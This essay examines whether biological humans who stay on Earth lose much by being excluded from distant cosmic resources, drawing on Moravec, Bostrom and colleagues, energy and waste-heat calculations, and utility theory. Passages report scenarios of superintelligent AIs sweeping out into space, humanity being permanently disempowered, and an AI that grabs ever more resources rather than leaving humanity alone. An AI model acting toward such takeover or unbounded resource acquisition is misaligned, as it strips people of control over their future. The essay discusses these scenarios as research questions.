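# Would biological humans want or need distant cosmic resources?

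## The claim that biological people lose little by staying behind

If technology advances far enough, spacecraft from the Solar System could settle other stars and eventually other galaxies. Many writers on the subject expect machines to do the travelling, so people who keep their biological bodies and stay on or near Earth might have no part in it. Some writers think these people would lose very little, because Earth can meet their wants. Others answer that control over the rest of the universe matters for fairness, Earth's safety and later generations, even if people on Earth consume very little.

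A woman living in Lisbon a few centuries from now could be 140 years old and have the health of a thirty-year-old. Machines would do the work that people once did for pay, and her share of the proceeds would buy more than a surgeon's salary buys today, including a house near the sea, any medicine that exists, travel, and time with her family. Meanwhile, self-copying spacecraft would be settling the nearer stars, and faster ones would be on their way to other galaxies. She would own nothing that they find, and nobody would ask her what to do with it.

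She is a biological human, meaning a person who has a living human body, however healthy or long-lived, and has not become software. The spacecraft are meant to obtain distant cosmic resources, which are matter and energy beyond the Solar System that something launched from Earth could in principle reach. She is excluded from these resources, with no share in them and no say over their use.

### How much is out there

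The usual figure of about 4 billion reachable galaxies comes from *Eternity in six hours* (2013), in which Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far a probe could get before the accelerating expansion of space put the remaining galaxies permanently out of reach. A probe launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach 4.13 billion bright galaxies, one launched at 80% could reach 762 million, and one launched at 50% could reach 116 million. For each of the roughly 8 billion people alive, that is about half a galaxy at the highest speed and about a seventieth of one at the lowest. A seventieth of a galaxy like the Milky Way is still more than three billion stars.

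Published star counts vary more, from 10^18 to 10^23. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives 4 × 10^20. The astronomy paper *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives the highest range, 10^21 to 10^23 stars in some 20 billion galaxies. Ord counts everything that a signal moving at the speed of light could affect and uses a higher estimate of galaxy density; each of these choices roughly doubles the number of galaxies. The disagreement hardly matters for the woman in Lisbon, because even the lowest figure would give each person now living an equal share of about 120 million stars.

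The distance matters more to her. According to the timetable in physicist Jay Olson's *Capturing the cosmos*, intelligent life could occupy every star visible to the naked eye within 1,000 years, the whole Milky Way in under a million, and the Local Group (the 55 galaxies, including ours, that gravity holds together) in about 20 million. Ord calculates that even at the speed of light, it takes 30 billion years, about twice the present age of the universe, to get to half of the reachable galaxies, and 100 billion years to get to 99% of them.

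People who stay on Earth could receive very little from distant galaxies. Olson estimates that they would wait at least 5 million years for even one picture from the closest big galaxy, and that no message could ever return to the Milky Way from seven in eight of the galaxies that fast probes eventually reach. Cargo could not return from those galaxies either, so they could not supply people on Earth with goods, whatever other value they might have.

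The same calculations help explain why machines would go and people would stay. Armstrong and Sandberg's proposed probe carries a device of about 30 grams that would land on an asteroid and build copies of itself from the rock. They note that a ship carrying human couples, life support and a factory would do the same job, but it would weigh thousands of tons and accelerate poorly. With the small device, a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could gather enough energy in about six hours to launch probes at every galaxy they could reach. Ord is more cautious about the engineering, but he also thinks such journeys would be particularly hard for biological humans.

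None of this rules out biological life in other galaxies. Olson imagines probes that carry genetic data and rebuild human bodies on arrival, and Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable stars could support about 10^35 biological human lives. The people who might lose out are those who stay at home, and they stay mostly because of the distance and travel time.

### Where the idea comes from

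The picture of a comfortable Earth beneath a sky full of machines owes much to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec wrote in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) that the universe awaits exploration and colonisation, but that biological humans, adapted to Earth, are ill-equipped for it. His essay *The Age of Robots* (1993) describes a future in which robots take over all production. Voters tax the robot companies and pay themselves the proceeds as a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth until the whole "original-model human race" has retired. Earth becomes a garden for "the meek", who may improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human bounds. Anyone who wants to go further, such as by becoming a robot, must give up the vote, the income, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In exchange, they get a severance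 payment large enough for a homestead in space, and complete freedom there.

Moravec's evidence that people would enjoy this came from places where many citizens already live well without much need to work. He cited Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money and foreign labour provide what the robots would, along with Switzerland and the easy hours of hunter-gatherers in a good climate. This evidence is suggestive at best, and it fits poorly with one detail of his scheme. To earn the money for their taxes, the robot companies have to keep inventing new products for ever more sophisticated, or jaded, human customers, so the economy depends on people continuing to want new things.

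Moravec's account is also less reassuring than it may seem. His retired humans have power, since they vote, tax, and write the laws that companies carry in their software, but he did not expect the arrangement to last. In the *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of the 1998 book *Robot*, "tame" superintelligences protect and support people "for a while", before humanity fades away and the future belongs to "wild" ones that sweep out into space. Moravec was not much alarmed, since he regarded the machines as humanity's children. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a short account of the book, reported his comparison of retired humans to pets or animals in a nature preserve. Moravec therefore supplies a scenario for the claim and some reason to think that people would be comfortable, but he did not argue that comfort was all they had at stake.

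Bostrom and colleagues came closer to that argument when they asked what good policy would look like if AI far beyond human ability made the world enormously rich. They call a value "resource-satiable" if a finite and perhaps tiny portion of the available wealth would fulfil it. Their example is a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone alive. Paying for it with 5% of world output would require the world economy to grow to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. That growth is small compared with the resources of 10^18 stars. They argue that in a world that rich, whether the powerful give anything at all matters more than whether they give away 1% or 10%. They call the minimal generosity they hope for "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

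Bostrom and colleagues suggest that power works in a similar way. Most people, they argue, would much rather be certain of power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. They appeal to intuition and cite no survey, but the claim fits the woman in Lisbon well enough. She may care a great deal about who runs her life and not at all about who runs a galaxy she will never see. Still, they recommend guaranteeing everyone a minimum of both power and income, rather than leaving anyone with nothing and dependent on the kindness of others. By 2026 the dispute had shifted to who would own the galaxies.

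### The argument, premise by premise

Whether the woman in Lisbon has lost much depends first on what kind of preferences she has. A preference is satiable if a finite amount of resources can satisfy it fully or almost fully. Her wishes to be free of pain and to have a house by the sea are both satiable. She might enjoy a second house, but she would not want a thousandth. A preference is insatiable if more resources always satisfy it noticeably better. A mathematician who wants to know as many theorems as possible has an insatiable preference if every larger computer finds theorems that the last one missed. Linear preferences are the extreme case, in which twice the resources are worth exactly twice as much. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, and who counts each life equally, has a linear preference, because to this person two galaxies full of happy people are twice as good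 as one.

The case for saying that biological people lose little then runs as follows.

1. The wants of biological people are satiable.
2. Earth and its surroundings can satisfy those wants.
3. People lose only what they would have used.

Therefore exclusion from distant cosmic resources costs biological people little.

If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows. It concerns only the loss to people who stay biological, so it leaves open whether the settlers use the galaxies well and whether they had any right to take them. It also allows for a small loss, since Earth may not quite satisfy every want.

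Taken literally, premise 1 is false, since a single person whose preferences are linear in resources is a counterexample. Its defenders need only the weaker claim that most of what most people want is satiable. But then the losses may be very uneven. If one person in a hundred would have used a galaxy, that person loses a great deal by being excluded, and the average loss across everyone would not show this. People who reject the premise usually point to aims that could use resources on this scale, such as creating as many good lives as possible or gathering knowledge without end, and ask how common these aims are and how strongly people hold them.

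Premise 2 is about supply, and it can fail even if every want is modest. A house by the sea uses few resources, but a population that keeps doubling will run out of coast, and a woman who means to live for a trillion years needs enough fuel to last that long. The 2025 forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also raises the problem of supply. It grants that humanity could live very well on a tiny share of the universe's resources, with superintelligent AIs holding nearly all the rest, but still counts the loss of some 4 billion galaxies as a lasting harm. One reason is that a mind confined to a small stock of matter can never grow to match the strongest AIs. That limit is real, but it mainly affects people who would want to become something other than biological humans, and the essay's "future of humanity" expressly includes minds that were never human. The other reason is that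 stored resources eventually run out, so a smaller stock means shorter lives for people and civilisations. That applies to biological people too, but on the essay's own account the shortage arrives only long after the age of stars, and Ord expects new stars to keep forming for at least another trillion years.

Premise 2 can also fail because some people may have modest wants about the distant places themselves, such as that nobody fills them with suffering or that they stay wild. No amount of matter on Earth would satisfy those wants. Olson adds that even people who want the universe left alone would have to send out probes to stop others from settling it, because a single later launch by anyone would undo a thousand years of restraint.

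People who find the argument obvious tend not to state premise 3, which treats resources purely as things to consume. In ordinary life they are rarely only that. Someone who owns a gold mine can sell it without ever visiting it. A person might likewise be able to sell a recognised entitlement to a share of distant galaxies, provided that the rules allow it and somebody wants to buy. Ownership aside, a person may have a right to be consulted about a decision this large and permanent, just as citizens vote on roads they will never drive on.

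The woman's safety would also depend on whoever holds the galaxies, since they would control far more resources than Earth does and her house in Lisbon would survive only as long as they allowed it. Moravec saw a similar problem within the Solar System, where he expected some activities to threaten Earth, and he proposed that the laws binding robot companies might expand to cover planetary defence. The woman may also have grandchildren, who may not share her contentment, and some of them may not want to remain biological. Others will already own the nearer stars by the time these grandchildren are old enough to say what they want.

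## How far the Earth and the Sun would go for a biological population

We can largely calculate whether Earth can supply everything the woman in Lisbon uses. We start with energy because enough of it would let people overcome most other shortages by recycling metals, desalinating seawater and growing food indoors.

### Energy and heat on Earth

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules (6 × 10^20 joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is an average of 1.9 × 10^13 watts (joules per second), or about 2.3 kilowatts per person. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, roughly 9,000 times the rate at which people use energy. The Sun's total output is 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about two billion times what Earth intercepts.

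Suppose that 10 billion people use 10 kilowatts each, a little over four times today's average. They could live better than that ratio suggests, because about two-thirds of today's energy supply is lost as heat before it does anything useful. Supply would not be an obstacle, since their total use would be 10^10 × 10^4 = 10^14 watts, or 0.06% of the 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight that Earth intercepts.

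Heat is a more serious limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, even if it does something useful first. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more. Ten billion people using 10 kilowatts each would release 10^14 watts of waste heat. Spread over Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, that is about 0.2 watts per square metre, compared with 0.04 today. At 100 kilowatts each, it would be 2 watts per square metre. For comparison, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts the combined heating effect of all human influences on the climate, mainly greenhouse gases, at 3.1 watts per square metre, and human-caused warming so far at 1.37 °C.

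Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple approximation for the warming that waste heat causes:

ΔT ≈ T₀ × Q ÷ ((1 − A) × S)

Here T₀ is Earth's present average surface temperature (288 kelvin), Q is the waste heat per square metre, A is the fraction of sunlight that Earth reflects (0.3), and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre). For Q = 2, the warming is 288 × 2 ÷ (0.7 × 1,360), or about 0.6 °C. The formula probably underestimates the warming, because it leaves out feedbacks that amplify it. When Balbi and Lingam compared the formula with detailed simulations of industrial regions, it gave 0.36 °C, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

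*Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) uses a three-dimensional climate model of Earth under a brighter Sun, and its results imply a higher estimate. With carbon dioxide held constant, 4.4% more sunlight warmed the planet by about 8 °C, and 8.1% more warmed it by 12 °C. Earth absorbs an average of 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, so 2 watts of waste heat per square metre is like 0.8% more sunlight. Scaling the warming in proportion gives about 1.5 °C. The table applies both methods to 10 billion people.

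| Energy use per person | Total (watts) | Share of intercepted sunlight | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilowatts | 10^14 | 0.06% | 0.2 | 0.06 to 0.15 °C |
| 100 kilowatts | 10^15 | 0.6% | 2 | 0.6 to 1.5 °C |
| 1,000 kilowatts | 10^16 | 6% | 20 | 6 to 12 °C |

Heat limits energy consumption on Earth long before the supply of sunlight does. At 1,000 kilowatts each, people would still be using only a small part of the available sunlight, but the heat they produced would make Earth dangerously warm. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6 °C might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide, and that 12 °C would make large areas uninhabitable for placental mammals, including people.

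How much our energy use warms the Earth depends partly on the source. Sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway adds no extra heat if it runs a refrigerator first. Solar panels still warm the planet a little, because they absorb light that Earth would otherwise have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add 30% as much heat as the power they deliver. Real panels add more, because they must cover more ground to deliver the same power.

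Energy from fusion reactors, from mirrors in space or from another star has no such advantage, because all of it adds new heat. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses the name "Kelvin Limit" for the extreme case in which waste heat brings Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. By Balbi and Lingam's full formula, 10 billion people would reach that limit if each used about 22 megawatts. Together they would be using more power than all the sunlight Earth intercepts, which an unlimited supply of imported energy would make possible. Even if the woman in Lisbon owned a galaxy's worth of power, she could not use most of it on Earth.

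None of this is a problem for people who are content with 10 kilowatts each. But world energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, and at that rate it would reach 10^14 watts in about a century and 10^16 watts in about 370 years. For Earth alone, then, the second premise depends on the first, because it holds only if demand for energy levels off within a few centuries.

### Using the rest of the Solar System

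People who want more than this could get round the heat limit in several ways. A sunshade that blocked 0.8% of sunlight would cancel 2 watts per square metre of waste heat, and one that blocked 8% would cancel 20. Moving Earth about 4% further from the Sun would have the same effect as the larger shade. People could also put their most energy-intensive industries in orbit, where machines radiate their heat straight into space, and send only the products down to Earth.

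People could also live in orbit. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) cites a design for rotating cylinders 461 kilometres in radius, made of carbon nanotubes. The asteroid belt has enough carbon for cylinders with 50 times Earth's land area. The belt's total mass is about 2 × 10^21 kilograms, or 200 million tonnes of raw material for each of 10 billion people, and Mercury would supply another 30 billion tonnes each.

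In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) therefore treats energy, rather than land, as the limit on the Solar System's population. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as Earth receives, so Newberry multiplies a population of 11 billion on Earth by two billion to get about 20 quintillion biological humans. If only 10 billion people shared the Sun's output, each would have 3.8 × 10^16 watts, or 2,000 times what the whole world uses now.

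It is hard to imagine what a biological person would do with that much power, though these calculations don't show that everyone could live where they want on Earth. Harry grants that some people may prefer solid ground, a clear sky and open horizons to the inside of a cylinder, and for them the heat limit still applies unless somebody builds the shade. But shades, orbiting factories and cylinders all use sunlight and materials from the Solar System, so none of them requires a second star.

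### What other stars could send

Information is the easiest thing to import. It weighs almost nothing and travels at the speed of light, so a picture or a scientific result from the nearest star would take about four years to arrive. People on Earth could benefit from discoveries made elsewhere, but only if settlers were willing to transmit them, and Harry points out that settlers would have no obligation to stay in touch.

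Goods are far harder to move. For a cargo ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, or 3 × 10^7 metres per second, accelerating one kilogram takes ½ × (3 × 10^7)² = 4.5 × 10^14 joules, and stopping it takes about as much again, even with perfect engines. The total would support one person at 10 kilowatts for nearly 3,000 years. The voyage from the nearest star would take about 40 years, and Harry notes that crossing 1% of the galaxy's diameter at this speed would take 10,000 years.

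Harry estimates that a good mixture of fusion fuel yields 1.3 × 10^14 joules per kilogram, so shipping it at this speed would take about seven times the energy it contains. Below about 4% of the speed of light, the fuel would yield more energy than the trip uses. At about that speed, a shipment would take a little over a century from the nearest star and more than 60 million years from Andromeda, the nearest big galaxy. Nearby stars, unlike other galaxies, might therefore be a useful fuel reserve for people who plan very far ahead.

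### The brightening Sun

The Sun brightens as it ages and will be about 9% brighter in a billion years. Earth's response depends largely on carbon dioxide. Rain washes the gas out of the air, and chemical reactions with rock then store its carbon. A hotter climate may speed up these reactions, but researchers disagree about how much, so Haqq-Misra and Wolf worked out what would happen at both extremes.

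If the reactions speed up a lot, they remove enough carbon dioxide to keep Earth at its present temperature, and plants starve for lack of it. Under the usual assumption about the minimum carbon dioxide plants need, the hardiest major group, which includes maize and sugar cane, would last another 1.35 billion years. Cacti and some water plants might last 1.84 billion. If the reactions hardly speed up at all, carbon dioxide stays at its present level and heat kills the land plants between 1.68 and 1.87 billion years from now. A widely used earlier estimate was only 0.9 billion years.

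People would struggle well before the last plants died. In the hot case, Earth would be 12 °C warmer in 0.9 billion years. In the other case, carbon dioxide would fall to 135 parts per million within half a billion years, below the usual minimum of 150 for the kind of photosynthesis that most plants rely on, including wheat and rice. Climate models predict that a runaway greenhouse effect, which would boil away the oceans, will start 1.1 to 2.2 billion years from now. A billion years is a reasonable round estimate of how long Earth will suit people if nobody intervenes.

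One older scheme that Harry examines would steer a large icy body past Earth every 6,000 years, so that its gravity pulled the planet slightly outwards each time. A million passes over 5 billion years would move Earth to one and a half times its present distance from the Sun. A single aiming error could destroy everything larger than bacteria, so Harry prefers a stream of oxygen from Jupiter. He also considers removing gas from the Sun to slow its burning. In his simulation, this kept Earth in the habitable zone for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion, and removing the gas would use about 1% of the Sun's output.

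The most ambitious plan is to block out the Sun altogether and replace it. Reactors floating in the atmospheres of the giant planets would fuse hydrogen and helium and beam the energy to Earth as artificial sunlight. Harry puts the available fuel at 4.9 × 10^40 joules. Earth receives 5.4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year, so the fuel would last about 9 quadrillion years (9 × 10^15).

Harry's paper shows that the Solar System contains enough energy and material, but it only assumes that someone can keep the machinery running almost indefinitely. Harry acknowledges that life on Earth would die within hours if the full sunshade failed. Still, losing the galaxies matters only if somebody can reach them. A civilisation that can send self-copying probes to them could probably also dim the sunlight on one planet by a few per cent, and it would have hundreds of millions of years to learn how.

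### Whether the stakes are lifespans

In 2026, critics of unequal ownership in space argued that people with fewer resources would miss out on years of life rather than bigger houses. If lifespan grows in proportion to free energy (energy that can still do work), a person with one galaxy will live about a thousandth as long as a person with a thousand galaxies.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, so it is worth working out how long biological people could live on what they have at home. The Sun will keep burning steadily for about another 5 billion years. Its remaining output is

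5 × 10^9 years × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds × 3.8 × 10^26 watts ≈ 6 × 10^43 joules.

Ten billion people at 10 kilowatts each use 10^14 watts, so this would last them

6 × 10^43 ÷ 10^14 = 6 × 10^29 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^22 years,

which is over a trillion times the present age of the universe.

This assumes capturing all of the Sun's light and storing it without loss, which nobody knows how to do. Unburnt fuel is a more realistic store because it keeps by itself. The fuel in the giant planets alone would support the same 10 billion people for 1.6 × 10^19 years. Both figures also assume that people live in compact habitats, since lighting the whole Earth takes about 1,700 times as much energy as the people on it use. They would have to recycle almost perfectly and steer the Solar System away from passing stars. Their numbers would also have to stay constant, because a population that grew by 1% a year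 would need the Sun's entire output within 3,000 years.

With a constant population, people would be unlikely to die from lack of fuel. Someone who never aged could still die in an accident. If the risk of death were one in a million each year, the average lifespan would be a million years. A person using 10 kilowatts for that long would need 3.2 × 10^17 joules, which about two and a half tonnes of fuel from the giant planets could provide. To live 10^19 years on average, a person would need to cut the yearly risk to one in 10^19. More resources might allow better protection, but it is hard to see how a second galaxy would make one person on Earth safer.

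The objection works better for minds that run as software, which could keep spare copies of themselves in many places. They could also do more computing with each joule by waiting, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature and the universe is cooling. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a civilisation that waited over a trillion years for the coldest conditions could do up to 10^30 times as much computing with the same energy. The total would still be finite, so a software mind with more stored energy could live longer. A human brain gains nothing from waiting, because it works at about 37 °C however cold the universe gets, and the person needs food throughout the wait.

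For biological people, the objection becomes strong again if they cannot count on the rest of the Solar System. People who controlled only Earth, with no right to Jupiter's gas or to a shade in front of the Sun, would have about a billion years. If they had the whole Solar System but never learned to use its fusion fuel, they would have until the Sun burned out, in about 5 billion years. Harry expects the last stars elsewhere to shine for 100 trillion years, 20,000 times longer. Even then, one small, long-lived star nearby would meet their needs.

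The calculation also doesn't show that the first share of fuel would satisfy someone who values every additional year of life equally. Even if that share lasted for 10^19 years, such a person would want a thousand times as much.

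## How value grows with resources, and which aims never run out of use for them

The Solar System could supply each of 10 billion people with about 4 trillion times the 10 kilowatts needed for a comfortable life. Whether people would benefit from the resources of other stars as well depends on how quickly extra resources lose value to them. Under economists' standard formula for this, much of the first premise depends on the size of one number.

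### Linear, logarithmic and bounded utility

Utility is the economist's measure of how well an outcome serves someone's preferences. The formula gives the utility u of having an amount c to consume:

u(c) = c^(1−η) ÷ (1 − η)

The parameter η (eta) sets how fast returns diminish. Each time c doubles, the value of one more unit falls by a factor of 2^η. Here c = 1 stands for the life of the woman in Lisbon on 10 kilowatts.

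If η is 0, the formula becomes u = c, so utility is linear and the billionth unit is worth as much as the first. If η is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the natural logarithm of c instead. With logarithmic utility, every doubling is worth the same, whether it takes her from 1 to 2 or from a billion to two billion. If η is above 1, utility is bounded, meaning it approaches a ceiling that no amount of resources can raise it past.

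Suppose η is 2, so that u = −1/c, and let her present consumption be 1. Her utility is then negative, but only differences in utility matter. Doubling her consumption from 0.5 to 1 raises her utility from −2 to −1. A further millionfold increase raises it from −1 to −0.000001, and no increase can bring it above zero. Even all the resources in the universe would therefore add no more to her utility than the doubling from 0.5 to 1 did.

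Logarithmic utility gives a very different answer. Bostrom and colleagues give a range for the number of reachable stars, with 10^20 at the top. If she held the same fraction of those stars as she holds of the Sun, she would be 10^20 times richer, or about 66 doublings. Getting from 10 kilowatts to her share of the Sun takes only 42. If she is shut out of the other stars, she misses 66 of 108 possible doublings, well over half of her potential gain.

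Diminishing returns therefore don't imply satiation. With logarithmic utility, an extra unit is worth a billion times less to someone who has a billion units than to someone who has one, but the richer person's utility can still rise without limit. To argue that people on Earth lose little, one has to show that η is above 1, not just above 0.

Some economists have tried to measure η, the elasticity of marginal utility. *The marginal utility of income* compares income with reported happiness in six large surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. Its estimates run from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined figure of 1.26. *New estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility for the UK* instead uses behaviour, including how people save and what insurance they buy, and estimates η at 1.5. Its confidence interval excludes 1, the value in the British government's official guidance.

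If η were 1.26 at every scale, a share of the Sun would already give the woman 99.95% of all the utility she could gain beyond her present life. Whether exclusion deprives her of most of what she could have had or almost none of it therefore depends on whether η is 1 or 1.26. The surveys cover the incomes of people in recent decades, and nobody has data on how it feels to be a trillion times richer. They also mostly measure what money does for the person who has it, so they could easily miss a wish about distant galaxies that no salary could have fulfilled.

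### Betting on the universe

The curves are easier to judge as bets. In the first bet, the woman has her life in Lisbon and risks losing half her consumption for a chance to multiply it by 10^20. In the second, she already has her share of the Sun and risks falling back to 10 kilowatts for a chance at the same fraction of every reachable star. The table shows the highest probability of losing that she would accept.

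| Utility | First bet: risk of halved consumption | Second bet: risk of falling from a share of the Sun to 10 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (η = 0) | All but 1 in 2 × 10^20 | All but 1 in 10^20 |
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 98.5% | 61% |
| Bounded, η = 1.26 | 84% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Bounded, η = 1.5 | 71% | 1 in 1.9 million |
| Bounded, η = 2 | 50% | 1 in 3.8 trillion |

Each entry comes from the point where the chance of losing times the utility lost equals the chance of winning times the utility gained. In the first bet with logarithmic utility, she risks one doubling to gain 66, so she accepts as long as losing is less than 66 times as likely as winning.

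Accepting the risks in the first column looks reckless. Few people with a good income would accept an 84% chance of losing half of it, whatever the prize. When utility is bounded, the highest acceptable risk in this bet is 1 ÷ 2^(η−1), so someone who would accept a risk of at most 10% is behaving as if η were about 4.3. This supports the first premise, because a higher η means faster satiation, although people may also refuse because they cannot imagine the prize.

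The second bet bears more directly on exclusion, because it starts from what people at home could have anyway. Someone with η = 1.5 would risk a place in a rich Solar System for the whole reachable universe only if the chance of losing it were less than one in a million. Someone with logarithmic utility would take the bet even if they were more likely to lose than win.

### When a small share is enough

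If most wants are bounded, a rich enough world can meet them with a very small share of its resources. This reasoning underlies what Bostrom and colleagues call "epsilon-magnanimity", or minimal generosity. In their example, a basic income for everyone takes 5% of world output, which they note is only half the average rate at which the ten richest Americans give. If that economy grew another thousandfold, the same payment would take 0.005%.

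Their other examples show how weak preferences can start to affect decisions as wealth grows. In one, a planner cares mostly about letting people eat meat cheaply and a little about animals. In a poor country, the planner permits factory farming because the alternative costs too much. As the country gets richer, the cost of sparing the animals shrinks relative to everything else, until even a faint concern for them is enough to change the decision. A planner with no concern for animals would keep permitting factory farming however rich the country became.

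Epsilon-magnanimity covers only satiable wants that nobody opposes except because of the resources they would use. The woman's house, medicine and income fit that description well, so she could have them without owning any part of the galaxies, as long as the galaxies' owners are at least slightly generous.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, applies similar reasoning to rivals in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. If two rivals each hold half of a fixed stock and one seizes 90% of the total, the winner gains 0.85 doublings and the loser loses 2.3. If the stock grows a thousandfold, an even split gives each side about 10 doublings, and seizing 90% gives the winner 10.8. Most of the benefit comes from the growth, so both sides have more reason to secure that growth than to fight over the division.

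Drexler admits in a footnote that logarithmic utility doesn't fully support this. The difference between half and 90% of the stock is 0.85 doublings, however large the stock becomes. He answers that most people would care far more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million, at least when judging both from their present position.

The argument depends less on psychology if seizing the larger share is dangerous. Suppose a rival who tries and fails is left with only half of the old stock. After a thousandfold expansion, someone with linear utility would still try for 90% of the new stock at any risk of failure up to 44%. With logarithmic utility the limit is 8%, and with η = 2 it is about 1 in 2,250. Drexler's conclusion therefore holds for most kinds of people, but not for those with linear preferences. He also makes an exception for the desire for power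 over others, which a larger stock does not satisfy.

### One insatiable want among many

The woman in these calculations wants only her own consumption, but real people want many things at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why that matters in *Can the AI be satisfied*. A diver with a broken air supply will fight to reach the surface, but people who have enough oxygen don't stockpile it. The wish to make the world better has no such limit. Somebody who wants both oxygen and a better world is insatiable overall, because getting enough oxygen doesn't satisfy the other wish. Yudkowsky and Soares are asking whether a superintelligent AI would ever leave humanity alone, but the same reasoning applies to a person.

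Suppose that the woman has bounded utility from her own consumption, with η = 2, and also wants there to be as many happy lives as possible. Her second wish is extremely faint. At her present standard of living, a unit of resources spent on it is worth a trillionth as much to her as a unit spent on herself. Her total utility is

U = −1/c + m ÷ 10^12

where m is the amount that goes to creating happy lives. Another unit of consumption is worth 1/c² to her, which stays above a trillionth until c reaches a million. She therefore spends her first million units on herself and everything after that on the cause. If she had 10^20 units, she would keep one part in 100 trillion. Her own consumption would add less than 1 to her utility, while the cause would add 100 million. In the first bet, she would now risk half her income for a one in 100 million chance of winning.

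This result may be too strong, because hardly anyone would take such a bet for a cause they barely care about. Either their concern for the cause is exactly zero, which seems unlikely for people who give even small amounts to charity, or their moral preferences also have diminishing returns. The objection requires a want whose value grows linearly with resources, or close to it, and not just one that persists after the others are satisfied.

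Yudkowsky and Soares include more aims than that, because an AI could always use more resources to become slightly more certain that it had achieved its goal, or to build defences against aliens who might arrive in millions of years. Any unmet want is enough for their argument, since an AI with no better use for a galaxy will use it for a tiny improvement. But how much someone would use is a poor guide to how much they would lose by going without. If a galaxy would raise the woman's confidence that her house is safe from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, she might gladly accept it as a gift but hardly miss it if she never received it.

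The same distinction helps when considering why astronomers see no sign of aliens. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that advanced societies may have no incentive to colonise entire galaxies. That explanation would require every powerful member of every such society to stop wanting more. A single member with a linear preference could send probes to other stars, even if everyone else lost nothing by staying at home.

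Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that people first spend on wants that are quickly satisfied, so as they get richer, more of their spending goes to wants that aren't. They expect most of the cosmos to go to whichever preferences have the most slowly diminishing returns, if people deliberately decide how to use it. These preferences need not be noble. Somebody might collect galaxies just to own them, or want ever more shrines to their own image.

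The behaviour of today's rich offers only modest support for the idea that extra wealth turns people towards causes. Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' total wealth at $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. If extra wealth reliably had this effect, the share ought to be higher. But billionaires presumably reinvest much of the rest, so the low figure doesn't show that they would rather spend the money on themselves.

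### Moral aims

Whether exclusion harms biological people with such wants depends on whether nearer resources could satisfy them, and on whether they need to own the galaxies or only care what happens there. Forethought's collector is an easy case because only owning distant galaxies would satisfy the collector, though holding a title deed on Earth might be enough.

A wish for as much wellbeing as possible is more common and harder to dismiss. Some philosophers hold that the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Using an estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies, Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* calculates that, on a linear view of this kind, an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. The Solar System alone could provide only a negligible share.

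Someone who wants there to be more happy people does not need to own the resources herself, because a galaxy of happy people is just as good to her if somebody else owns it. But she does need its owners to want roughly what she wants. Forethought argues that this is a demanding condition, because the best use of a given amount of matter is probably far better than almost any other. Settlers with a slightly different idea of happiness could therefore lose most of the value as she sees it. She would lose nothing by being excluded if they shared her idea exactly, but otherwise she could lose nearly everything she cares about beyond her own life.

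Many people's moral aims seem smaller than this. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are happy and free, with war abolished and Earth restored to a natural paradise. On a linear view of value, a guarantee of that future is worse than a gamble with a 0.001% chance of the best possible use of all the galaxies and a 99.999% chance of human extinction. Using Forethought's count of 10^22 stars, the gamble is about 10^17 times as good as a paradise around one star. Anyone who finds this absurd probably has a bounded view of moral value, at least for human achievements, and a flourishing Solar System may already achieve most of the value possible on that view.

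Even someone who thinks value is bounded can have reason to want distant galaxies. If the bound applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, then anything people from Earth do changes the total only slightly. Over such a small change, a smooth value curve is almost straight, so this person would treat the galaxies much as someone with a linear preference does.

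A person might also count good and bad separately, with equal limits on how good and how bad things can be. Suppose one happy star system gets her more than halfway to the first limit, and one miserable star system gets her more than halfway to the second. Then a civilisation that filled 10^22 star systems and made only one of them miserable would lose more than half of the achievable value. She has no use for a second star of her own, but she has a very strong interest in how others use the rest, so a binding rule against cruelty would serve her better than owning a billion galaxies.

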